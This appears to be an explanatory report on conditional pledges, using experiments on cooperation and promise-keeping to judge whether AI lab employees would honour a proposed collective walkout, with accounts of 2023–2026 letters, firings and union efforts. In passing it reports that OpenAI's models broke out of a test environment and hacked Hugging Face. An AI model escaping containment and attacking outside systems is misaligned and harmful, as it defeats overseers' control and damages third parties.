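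Both motives are weaker in a big campaign. A student who cheats her partner disappoints one person and costs that person $12, while a Free State signer who stays in Ohio disappoints nobody in particular, because nobody is expecting her by name. She may still move if she mainly cares about keeping her word, but if she mainly cares about other people's expectations, she has less reason to move once she suspects the other signers have stopped expecting it.

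### People who cooperate if others do

In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) tested something close to a conditional pledge, but didn't ask anyone for a promise. They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep each token or put it into a common pool, where it paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Each token in the pool earned the group 1.6 tokens but left its giver 0.6 tokens worse off.

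The students filled in a table with how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. The experimenters then chose one member of each group at random and automatically set her contribution from her table, based on what the others had given. So a student who wrote that she would give 10 tokens if the others averaged 10 might have to give them.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, meaning that they gave more when the others gave more. Threshold pledges seem designed for such people. About 30 per cent gave nothing, however much the others gave. Most of the rest gave more as the others' contributions rose to a certain point, then gave less as those contributions rose further.

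The typical conditional cooperator gave slightly less than the others did. This hardly matters in a single round, but if people keep adjusting to one another and giving slightly less each time, contributions shrink even though many members are willing to cooperate. A pledge can fail in this way without anyone intending to cheat.

A conditional pledge should attract conditional cooperators, so its signers may include fewer free riders than a random group of students. But it won't keep free riders out, because they can sign without giving anything up, and their signatures bring the others closer to acting. Also, the experimenters carried out the students' conditional offers for them, whereas PledgeBank's signers had to act for themselves.

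### A game with a threshold

In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Alessandro Tavoni and three colleagues (2011) let 240 students, in groups of six, make non-binding pledges towards a group target. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into the group's joint account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50 per cent chance that everyone in the group would lose all their remaining money.

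The computer fixed the first three rounds. In half of the groups it made everyone pay €2 a round, so at the start of the fourth round the account held €36 and each student had €34. The group still needed €84, or €14 from each member. These are one student's average winnings if she gives €14 more or nothing more:

| What the other five give from then on | She gives €14 | She gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
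| Nothing | €10 | €17 |
| €14 each | €20 | €17 |
| Enough to reach the target without her | €20 | €34 |

In the middle row, her €14 takes the group over the threshold, so she does better by paying even if she cares only about money. The resident in Tabarrok's flood, by contrast, gains by staying home whenever the others build the dike. But a student should stop paying if she expects the others to give up or to make up the difference themselves.

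In two of the game's four versions, the students announced twice during the game what they intended to give, but the announcements weren't binding. Ten groups played each version. When everyone had paid the same at the start, five groups reached the €120 target without announcements and seven did with them. In the other two versions, the computer had made half the members pay €4 a round at the start and the other half nothing. Two of the ten groups then reached the target without announcements, and six of the ten did with them.

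So talk helped, and it seems to have helped most when members started out unequal and had to agree on who should catch up. But each version had only ten groups, so a difference of two groups could easily be luck, and even a difference of four isn't conclusive. Seven of the twenty groups that made pledges still failed.

The setting made these promises more likely to be kept than most. After each round, the students could see what the others had paid and had time to respond. The sums were small, the students were in the same room for about an hour, and they all knew the exact target. People who pledge to move within five years know much less about what other signers are doing. They also don't know how many signers must act for the effort to be worthwhile, because the threshold is only the number of people who must sign.

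Reminders that mention other people can also help outside the laboratory. According to *Increasing Blood Donor Pledge Fulfillment*, people who had pledged to give blood were more likely to turn up if the reminder also named two other donors, or just said that two others would donate at the same time. Their pledges hadn't been conditional, and they could have given blood alone.

### From intention to action

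When people break promises, it is usually because they forget, get busy or find the task harder than they expected, rather than because they are free riding. Psychologists have studied this for decades by asking people what they intend to do and later checking whether they did it.

In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb (2016) conclude from research on intentions that people act on them about half the time. Almost all of the gap comes from people who intend to act and don't, rather than from people who act without intending to. Much of the evidence concerns health behavior, such as exercise and cancer screening. None of these intentions depended on a threshold, and most were answers to a questionnaire rather than promises to another person.

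People who intend to exercise may differ in many other ways from people who don't, so Webb and Sheeran's *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006) also pooled 47 experiments that had tried to change people's intentions. On average, the experiments strengthened intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation, a fairly large shift, but changed behaviour by only 0.36, about half as much.

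Intentions predict action best when they stay the same between the day someone states them and the day she can act. A long delay gives them time to change. It also makes signing more attractive, because a distant burden feels smaller than it will when it arrives. Suppose agreeing to help gives a person a good feeling that she rates at 6, and helping is a burden that she rates at 10. If the burden is a year away, it may feel like only 5, so she signs sincerely. A year later, she still rates the good feeling of going through with it at 6, but the burden now feels like the full 10. She will back out unless she rates the harm of breaking her word at more than 4.

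Organisers can make people more likely to keep their pledges. In experiments with charitable pledges, people who got a thank-you note between pledging and paying were more likely to pay. Sheeran and Webb recommend planning when, where and how to act. A signer who has chosen a moving date and found a flat to rent has fewer decisions left than one who intends to move sometime in the next five years.

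This research suggests that fewer than half of the people who promise to do something demanding in the distant future will do it, and the results for the Free State Project's main pledge fit that prediction. The research doesn't show how far below half the rate would be, because hardly any of it concerns acts like changing jobs or moving to another state. It also doesn't show how often people carry out conditional intentions. Someone who signed when the list was 15,000 names short may never have intended to move, only believed that she would form that intention if the threshold was reached.

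An average based on gym visits and screening appointments can also underestimate how many people will keep a pledge. At least half of the Slovak doctors who gave notice in 2011 left their jobs, despite the threat of prison. But they had a fixed date only two months away, and backing out took more effort than going through with it.

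## What have AI lab employees done after signing letters and threats?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have launched the pledge proposed for AI researchers that May, so no lab employee has had to decide whether to keep it. The closest test came in November 2023, when more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit and the board gave in before any of them had to leave. Lab employees signed several large letters in 2026, but none committed signers to do anything, and only a few people are known to have resigned over the same concerns. Others have started to organise, and staff at Google DeepMind in London will soon vote on a union.

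### The pledge proposed in May 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a pledge to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement". It leaves open how many signers would be needed at each lab and how many months the stoppage would last, and suggests seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

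Every lab has to reach N signers separately. If N is 100, and 500 people sign at each of six labs but only 99 sign at the seventh, none of the 3,099 signers is bound by the pledge. This rule protects signers from having to stop while a rival lab carries on, but it also means that too few signers at one lab can block the pledge everywhere. The author asked whether Western researchers would still take part if the Chinese labs were left out, and whether a version without those labs would be worthwhile.

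The plan starts with a survey asking lab employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. If enough of them would sign, the organisers would build a secure website to collect signatures. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would keep the names confidential unless the pledge was triggered. Until then it would show only a running count for each lab, without naming the lab, such as 27 at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org B". Signers could watch the counts and make plans as the trigger came closer.

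Publishing the names when the pledge is triggered would show who had signed, but it would still be hard to tell who had kept the pledge, because "walk away" could mean many things. A signer could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to the office and refuse to work on anything but safety. Someone who already works only on safety could keep the pledge without changing anything. Colleagues would have trouble telling whether a signer who still came to the office had stopped doing other work.

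Signers could revoke the pledge if their circumstances changed, and were supposed to do so if they left their lab. The author knew of no way to check a work email address without some risk that the employer would find out. The survey would probably also need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or similar institution as a partner.

The author expected some people to refuse for fear of losing their jobs, income or visas. Researchers at Chinese labs might face worse than dismissal. Others might think that their own work was harmless, that the benefits of advanced AI outweighed the risks, or that a stoppage would change nothing.

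The inspiration was partly a moratorium by synthetic biologists, who stopped working towards "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. The author acknowledged that the two communities differ in many ways. The biologists gave up one line of research, whereas an AI researcher would be giving up her employer's main business.

The author thought the project would be useful even if too few people signed, because a low count would be evidence against leaving the industry to regulate itself. But people who think AI researchers are not very worried could cite the same count as evidence for their view.

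One commenter doubted that a walkout would slow AI progress much if progress depended more on computing power and data than on researchers. The commenter also estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join. The author replied that most people still thought the labs needed their researchers, but that the period in which a walkout could have a major impact might be ending.

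The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. No one appears to have run the survey or built the website.

Abu Baker (2026) suggested something similar on the same forum in November, in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. Technical researchers at all the major labs, and others working independently or for governments, would strike for two weeks to a month and spend the time lobbying for an international pause. If executives and governments made no progress, the researchers might strike again. He set no threshold and opened no sign-up page, and he called it "an idea rather than a confident proposal". Unlike the May pledge, this strike comes with a demand, so part of its value is the threat of another strike.

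### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Greg Brockman, the company's president, left in protest. By Monday morning Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had announced that it would hire both men to run a new research group.

That day OpenAI employees sent the board an open letter saying they "may choose to resign" and join the new group at Microsoft. They added that they would do this "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter became public, and the number soon passed 700. One signer was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss Altman.

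The letter threatened resignations but set no date and no threshold for how many people had to sign before anyone would leave. The phrase "may choose to resign" also left signers free to stay, although the sentence about acting imminently sounds like a promise. Someone who stayed after the board refused could have said that she had only raised the possibility of leaving.

The OpenAI employees also risked less than the Slovak doctors who gave notice in 2011, who faced unemployment and possibly prison. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone, and Microsoft's chief technology officer said publicly that it would match their pay. They hadn't signed contracts with Microsoft, but if it kept its word, leaving would have meant changing employers and perhaps working in a slower bureaucracy.

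Employees had strong reasons to sign whether or not they meant to leave. They had a share sale coming up that might collapse with the company. The first signers took some risk, since the board they were threatening still employed them, but this risk had almost gone by the time 700 people had signed. Once nine out of ten colleagues had signed, an employee who stayed off the list because they agreed with the board or didn't want to work for Microsoft would have stood out.

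Business Insider reported the following month that OpenAI employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft, and that some had felt pressured to sign. Its report relied on a few anonymous employees, so it doesn't show what share of the 700 were bluffing. No one seems to have polled the signers.

Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a new board. One of the old directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat, so the employees had not got everything they demanded. Taken literally, their letter still called on them to leave, but nobody treated it that way because they had wanted Altman back and he was returning.

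The signers therefore no longer had to carry out their threat, and it is unknown whether they would have. The board, like the Czech health minister, may have settled without believing all of the threat. The episode shows that almost an entire lab can sign within a day or two when the chief executive is on the signers' side and a rich company has offered them jobs. A pledge to stop work on new models would have neither the chief executive's support nor such a job offer.

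### Letters against military work

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to hold to the same limits. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts the total number of signatories at nearly a thousand. Lovely's May article, *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, gives nearly 1,000 at Google alone and over 100 at OpenAI.

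The signers had a theory much like PledgeBank's. They wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Signing showed people at the rival company that they had allies, but not what those allies would do if the executives gave in anyway.

A second letter followed in April, signed only by Google employees. More than 600 of them asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to keep Google's AI out of classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the signers as warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes".

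By early May, Google, OpenAI and several other companies had agreed to let the Pentagon put their AI to "any lawful use" in classified work, so neither group of signers got what it had asked for. The signers had not said what they would do in that case, so nobody broke a promise by carrying on as before. No mass resignation or walkout seems to have followed.

Letters had worked better at Google a few years earlier. Thousands of employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let it lapse in 2019. But in 2024, Lovely notes, the company fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. An employee who signed a letter in 2026 could see that she might be fired if she went further.

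Anthropic's staff may have had more influence over their employer. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers there complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But they were pressing executives who had already refused the Pentagon once.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest letter of the year, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The letter warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. It asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace that work. An early copy has 1,171 signatures, and the total had passed 1,300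 by September.

The signers didn't ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network, as saying that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, a strong supporter of the letter, thought so many people could sign because they didn't have to agree that it was time to slow down, or even on how dangerous AI was.

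He also passed on a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of people listing each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are low partly because the staff counts include people who don't do research. The share was much higher among senior researchers, according to thezvi. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several founders of Anthropic.

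Their presence also made it safe to sign. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Google was less enthusiastic, and Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, quote only a line from the company about developing AI "safely and securely". An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with her boss, so we learn what policy she supports but almost nothing about what she would give up for it.

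Even so, the statement would have missed the threshold in the May proposal, which needs N people at every lab. According to thezvi, xAI was the one company conspicuously missing, and none of the reports mentions signers at Alibaba or DeepSeek. Three of the seven labs seem to have supplied few or no signers, even though the statement was only a request and signing it required no sacrifice.

The companies' next steps were mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while investigating incidents like the Hugging Face hack, partly in response to their employees' concerns, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan 2026). But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman told his staff that OpenAI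 was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal law that would make it hard to stop a company from training a model. The Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks these conditions would make the power almost impossible to use, though a company could defend them as protection against a capricious government. The July signatories asked for tools to pace AI but didn't say what would count as adequate, so they can't easily accuse Anthropic of going back on the endorsement.

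### One resignation and many sympathisers

Early in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" rather than put their heads down.

Many employees agreed with Coxon and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and gave a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, the most worried employees are generally not the ones who leave.

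This needn't be hypocrisy. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed no rival would act as responsibly, so it was better for Anthropic to get there first. A safety researcher who accepts that argument will think that leaving makes a catastrophe more likely. She might still join a stoppage that covered every lab, since her reason for staying is that the others would carry on without her. That is the case for a conditional pledge, but nobody has offered one to researchers like her.

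Coxon is one person, equal to less than a tenth of one per cent of the more than 1,300 who signed the July statement. The comparison is unfair to the signers, who never promised to resign. Coxon also never made his departure depend on anyone else's, and he may not have signed the statement. Some people leave without telling the press why, but reporters would almost certainly have noticed if a large group had quit together over safety.

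After Coxon left, AI workers who stayed urged their executives to pause development, according to a New York Times article based on interviews with a dozen employees and reprinted in the Irish Times. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Speaking out individually is riskier than being the 900th person to sign a letter the chief executive has signed, but it is much less drastic than stopping work. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

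### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

About two days after Coxon's announcement, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, introduced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project. Its stated aims are "stronger safeguards" and helping workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin said that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave too, and she encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

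The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author is in touch with the organisers and vouches for them, explained their thinking more fully in November. The coalition already supports interested employees and is looking into other ways of organising. Employees don't need a recognised union for this, because American labour law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers. The blog suggests demanding, among other things, that companies keep promises they made in September, such as giving independent evaluators the same access as employees.

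Its most ambitious suggestion comes close to a conditional pledge. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and say they must because Anthropic will build one if they don't. An employee group at OpenAI could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic built such a model. If the Anthropic group said yes, both groups could refuse to build one, and neither company would have to fear that the other was racing ahead.

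This arrangement has advantages over the May proposal because it needs two groups instead of seven, and their members would know one another. They would also be refusing one particular project, which is easier to check than a general halt to work on AI models. But Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that two labs can't stop a third from building the model and that the deal might be legally borderline. The example is also hypothetical, and neither the blog nor the newspaper report gives the coalition's membership or mentions a planned strike.

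### OpenAI's employees in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI's staff have won some changes without striking. At the end of September it emerged that Brockman, who had returned with Altman in 2023, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development. Some researchers had openly criticised the group. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, credits the employees. Staff told Curi that they had also helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

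An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the speed of its technology's progress ultimately drove its policy positions. Curi's sources said that executives across the industry were also reacting to a political backlash and to safety incidents. The employees probably made some difference, but it isn't possible to say how much.

If they did, it was partly because executives feared losing them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to put safety first and accept regulation to keep top researchers. Executives can act on this fear even if no employee has threatened to leave, so no one has to show that they would.

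On 1 October news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and that people familiar with the matter said it had accused them of sharing it with an outside safety organisation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thought the company was punishing whistleblowers. About a month later, Astral Codex Ten wrote that the accusations now seemed false, though its author openly sides with the organisers.

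None of the accounts mentions colleagues stopping work in protest at the dismissals, though these were an obvious occasion for it. This isn't evidence that OpenAI's employees would break a pledge, since they hadn't made one and many may have believed the company. But Anthropic staff had publicly backed a colleague who left by choice a few weeks earlier, and taking action for the three people OpenAI dismissed appears to have been harder than voicing support.

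### The union vote at Google DeepMind

In May, Lovely reported that DeepMind's employees in Britain had voted to unionise, the first at any frontier lab to do so. That was presumably a vote among union supporters to seek recognition, because a formal election had still not been held on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two of the union's supporters in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. If more people vote yes than no in that election, the union will negotiate for all 1,200 DeepMind employees in London.

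The military contracts are the main reason for the campaign. One worker said in May that reports of the coming Pentagon deal were a particular motive, and others object to the Israeli military's use of Google's technology. The union is so far the clearest example of lab employees going further after letters failed, although it isn't known how many of its supporters signed either letter.

An employee risks much less by voting yes than by striking. The organisers hope that more than half of the office will vote and that most of them will vote yes. If 601 people voted, the union could win with 301 votes, a quarter of the staff. It would then represent many people who had never said they would stop work for it.

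The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for instance on technology that would let governments kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on them. With that right, an employee could turn down a military project without breaching her contract, and would need far less courage to keep a promise to do so. Management argues that a union may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, so winning the vote would not settle whether employees get the right to refuse.

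Sofia Liguori, a researcher who took part in the campaign, resigned before the vote because she thought DeepMind's military contracts lacked proper human oversight. She also published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticising the company. DeepMind is now considering amending such clauses in existing contracts, and employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made managers more cautious with the union. Liguori alone seems to have got more from the company than the 600 who wrote to Pichai, though she was asking it to give up much less.

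No one has announced a work stoppage. Liguori thinks the companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, but she told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

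## What would decide whether AI lab employees acted once a pledge triggered?

After a pledge triggered, each signer at an AI lab would have to decide again whether to stop work, and much of her risk would depend on how many colleagues joined her. A lab can dismiss five people and carry on, but it would struggle to replace several hundred researchers at once. Signers would therefore have less to fear if they expected a large turnout, and a few people breaking the pledge early could lead many others to keep working.

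### The shares she might lose

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees hold a combined $232 billion in equity, or nearly $44 million each on average, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026).

Most of them have far less than that. Employees own their vested equity outright, but normally forfeit the rest if they leave. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million of vested equity before tax, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. If so, at least 2,500 of the current staff had less. At the end of September, holders of Anthropic's stock options had paper gains of $119 billion. About $73 billion of that had vested, and they would have to stay to earn the other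 $46 billion.

Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its staff have been there for less than two years, and their equity has probably had little time to vest. These recent hires would lose most of the equity they were promised if they were dismissed. Early employees have more vested equity, and the listing lets them sell some of it. Those who aren't founders could sell 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* puts the most that could be sold on the first day at 316 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price of $83, though this includes shares held by former employees and some outside investors.

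OpenAI hasn't listed yet, so its staff can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, and they may worry that a stoppage would spoil a future listing. Anthropic's employees have less reason to wait now that their company has listed. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing, raised the possibility that they would leave.

A stoppage could also reduce the value of shares that employees already own. Suppose a signer has $4 million in Anthropic shares and the stoppage cuts the price by a fifth. She loses $800,000, but she would lose it even if she stayed at work while the others stopped. Fear of a lower share price is therefore a good reason not to sign but a weak reason to back out once the pledge triggers, unless her own absence would decide whether the stoppage held. She would also have trouble selling before the stoppage.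 After the two early selling windows, most employees must schedule sales in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

For someone with a lot of unvested equity, the lab's response matters much more than a few months without pay. Suppose a signer earns $400,000 a year and has $4 million of equity that will vest evenly over the next four years. If the lab treats a three-month stoppage as unpaid leave, she loses $100,000 in pay and $250,000 in vesting. If it fires her on the first day, she loses the whole $4 million and three months' pay. Her expected loss is about $540,000 if the chance of dismissal is 5 per cent, and about $2.2 million if it is 50 per cent. A new employer might make up some of the loss.

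### Sixty days to find a sponsor

A foreign researcher could also lose the right to stay in the country. According to *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, the May proposal for a pledge, people on visas such as the H-1B, a common US work visa for skilled foreigners, have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing their jobs. If the lab dismissed her at the start of a three-month stoppage, the 60 days would run out before the stoppage ended. Other AI labs would probably be keenest to hire her, but she couldn't go back to advancing models without breaking her pledge. A university or safety organisation could hire her instead, if it had the money and real work for her.

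The proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. This isn't the share of lab employees on visas, since many will have become citizens or permanent residents. But if a stoppage needed nearly every signer, it could fail even if only a small minority had no choice but to stay at work.

Visa holders may also worry about how the government would react. Anthropic warned investors in its listing documents that its public positions on AI could provoke hostile treatment from officials, including visa decisions that affect its employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. A researcher on a visa who joined a well-publicised stoppage would have reason to fear similar treatment.

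### Which stoppages does American law protect?

Under American labour law, a company can't fire employees for planning demands together or for striking over working conditions, according to Astral Codex Ten, which isn't offering formal legal advice. Employees may also strike over the danger AI poses to the public, but the company can then fire them for it. Arguing that human extinction would harm working conditions probably wouldn't protect them, because the threat has to harm working conditions more than it harms everything else.

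The May pledge seems to fall outside this protection, because its signers would stop work to slow the race and press governments to act, and would demand nothing from their employer. They would have a better claim to protection if they were striking over whistleblower rights, outside audits or the staffing of safety teams. Astral Codex Ten suggests starting with AI that automates AI research, since the threat to researchers' own jobs might win over colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe. But adding a demand would turn the pledge into a threat pledge, and a lab could call off the stoppage by conceding.

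Even when a strike is legally protected, the company may hire replacements, and strikers can come back to find their jobs filled. The law doesn't cover supervisors, which could exclude some of the senior people whose absence would matter most. It also generally doesn't protect partial strikes, in which employees come to work and draw their pay but refuse some of their tasks. The May proposal allows employees to come in and refuse everything except safety work, which could be one of the legally riskiest ways to keep the pledge, though it may look like the gentlest.

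A company can also give another reason for firing someone. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers for mishandling information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said in the same article that the company had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face hack, and had put nothing in writing. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whoever is right, a striker who believed her employer had invented a reason to fire her might need months to prove it, and her 60 days would have run out by then.

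Astral Codex Ten argues that legal protection hardly matters, because good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and no lab would want to fire dozens of them. That is plausible for dozens, but the OpenAI case shows that a lab will fire three, even three whom thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, describes as central to its safety efforts.

### Her influence at work

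Someone who stops work may lose her say in what the lab does. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, which he can no longer do from inside OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, thought colleagues would read the firings as a warning that they "could be next". A signer who feared dismissal might reasonably decide she could do more good by staying and arguing.

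Employees can't easily replace that influence by voting their shares. At Anthropic, one share held jointly by the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees also have special shares that let them vote on certain questions, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. On ordinary matters, they have to persuade or pressure the founders.

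A temporary stoppage puts less of this influence at risk than resigning does, because the signer plans to come back. But she may not come back to the same job, since a manager who wants to avoid the publicity of firing her could instead give the interesting projects to someone more dependable.

### What would help her go through with it

The same signer may be freer to act than most people who make conditional pledges. Some lab employees have enough savings to live without a salary for years, and other employers want their skills. She would also give up much less than someone who promised to move to New Hampshire, since the May proposal asks only for a break of some months. If the organisers collected the signatures within weeks, few signers would have forgotten the pledge or changed jobs by the time it was triggered.

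Colleagues could also see some of what she did. In an office, they would notice an empty desk or a silent chat account, and a team that signed together would know who had stayed at work. The experiments on promises suggest that this would make people more likely to keep the pledge, at least if they believed their colleagues were counting on them. It would help less at a lab where many people worked from home, or where half the signers described their absence as a holiday.

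People who pledge to stop work for several months also have to keep the pledge every working day until the deadline. A researcher on strike can go back the next Monday, whereas someone who pledged to move house has mostly finished once they have moved. If 5 per cent of those still on strike return each week, only about half will be out after three months and about a quarter after six. The completion rate could therefore be low even if turnout on the first day was high.

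### Is the employees' leverage shrinking?

Several people who want lab employees to organise think they should hurry. Astral Codex Ten warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could start making researchers obsolete as soon as next year. Lovely similarly argues that researchers are working to replace themselves and will lose their leverage before everyone else does. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to automate AI research in this way, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

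Anthropic could also wait out a strike. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its annual revenue is more than $6.6 million per employee, but that money comes from existing models, which customers could keep paying for while the researchers were on strike.

On the other hand, labs still seem to need people. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes recursive self-improvement as something AI can't yet do. Anthropic's workforce has grown more than fivefold since 2024, and the company told investors that it might be unable to keep key staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning is weak evidence, because companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of. The hiring is stronger evidence, because Anthropic paid for it. Idle months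 would also be expensive, because Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of those contracts.

Automation could give a few senior researchers more leverage, even as most employees lost it, until models could direct AI agents themselves. If one researcher directs twenty agents and nobody else understands the project, her absence stops the work of all twenty, but hardly anything stops if a colleague or another model can take over. How easily such researchers could be replaced probably varies from team to team, and the labs don't publish anything that would settle it.

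Even if researchers still have plenty of leverage, it may not last as long as the Free State Project took to reach its threshold, so organisers may have less time to collect signatures.

### How many signers would be needed?

Suppose a stoppage needs 300 people to have any effect. If some signers will defect, more than 300 have to sign:

| Share of signers who stop work | Signers needed for 300 to stop | Share of all frontier lab staff |
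|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1,250 | 7–9% |
| 40% | 750 | 4–5% |
| 80% | 375 | 2–3% |

The 24 per cent comes from the Free State Project's own counts, which imply that at most that share of the signers who hadn't yet moved at the trigger went on to move. The 40 per cent is roughly what its smaller pledge, the First 1000, achieved at best, and the 80 per cent is an optimistic guess. At 6 per cent, the Free State Project's lowest plausible rate, the stoppage would need 5,000 signers.

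The last column relies on Wang's guess, quoted by thezvi, that the 1,386 people who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter made up 8 to 10 per cent of frontier lab employees. The LinkedIn counts of lab staff suggest a larger workforce, and so smaller shares. Either way, at a completion rate of 24 per cent, the organisers would need almost as many signers as that letter had, and the letter asked for no sacrifice.

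Recruiting 300 divided by the completion rate gives only about an even chance of success. If each of 375 signers independently has an 80 per cent chance of stopping work, the expected turnout is 300, and the actual turnout will fall short nearly half the time. About 390 signers would raise the chance of success to 95 per cent. But the extra 15 would not be enough if the completion rate were really 70 per cent, because only about 273 of the 390 would then be expected to strike.

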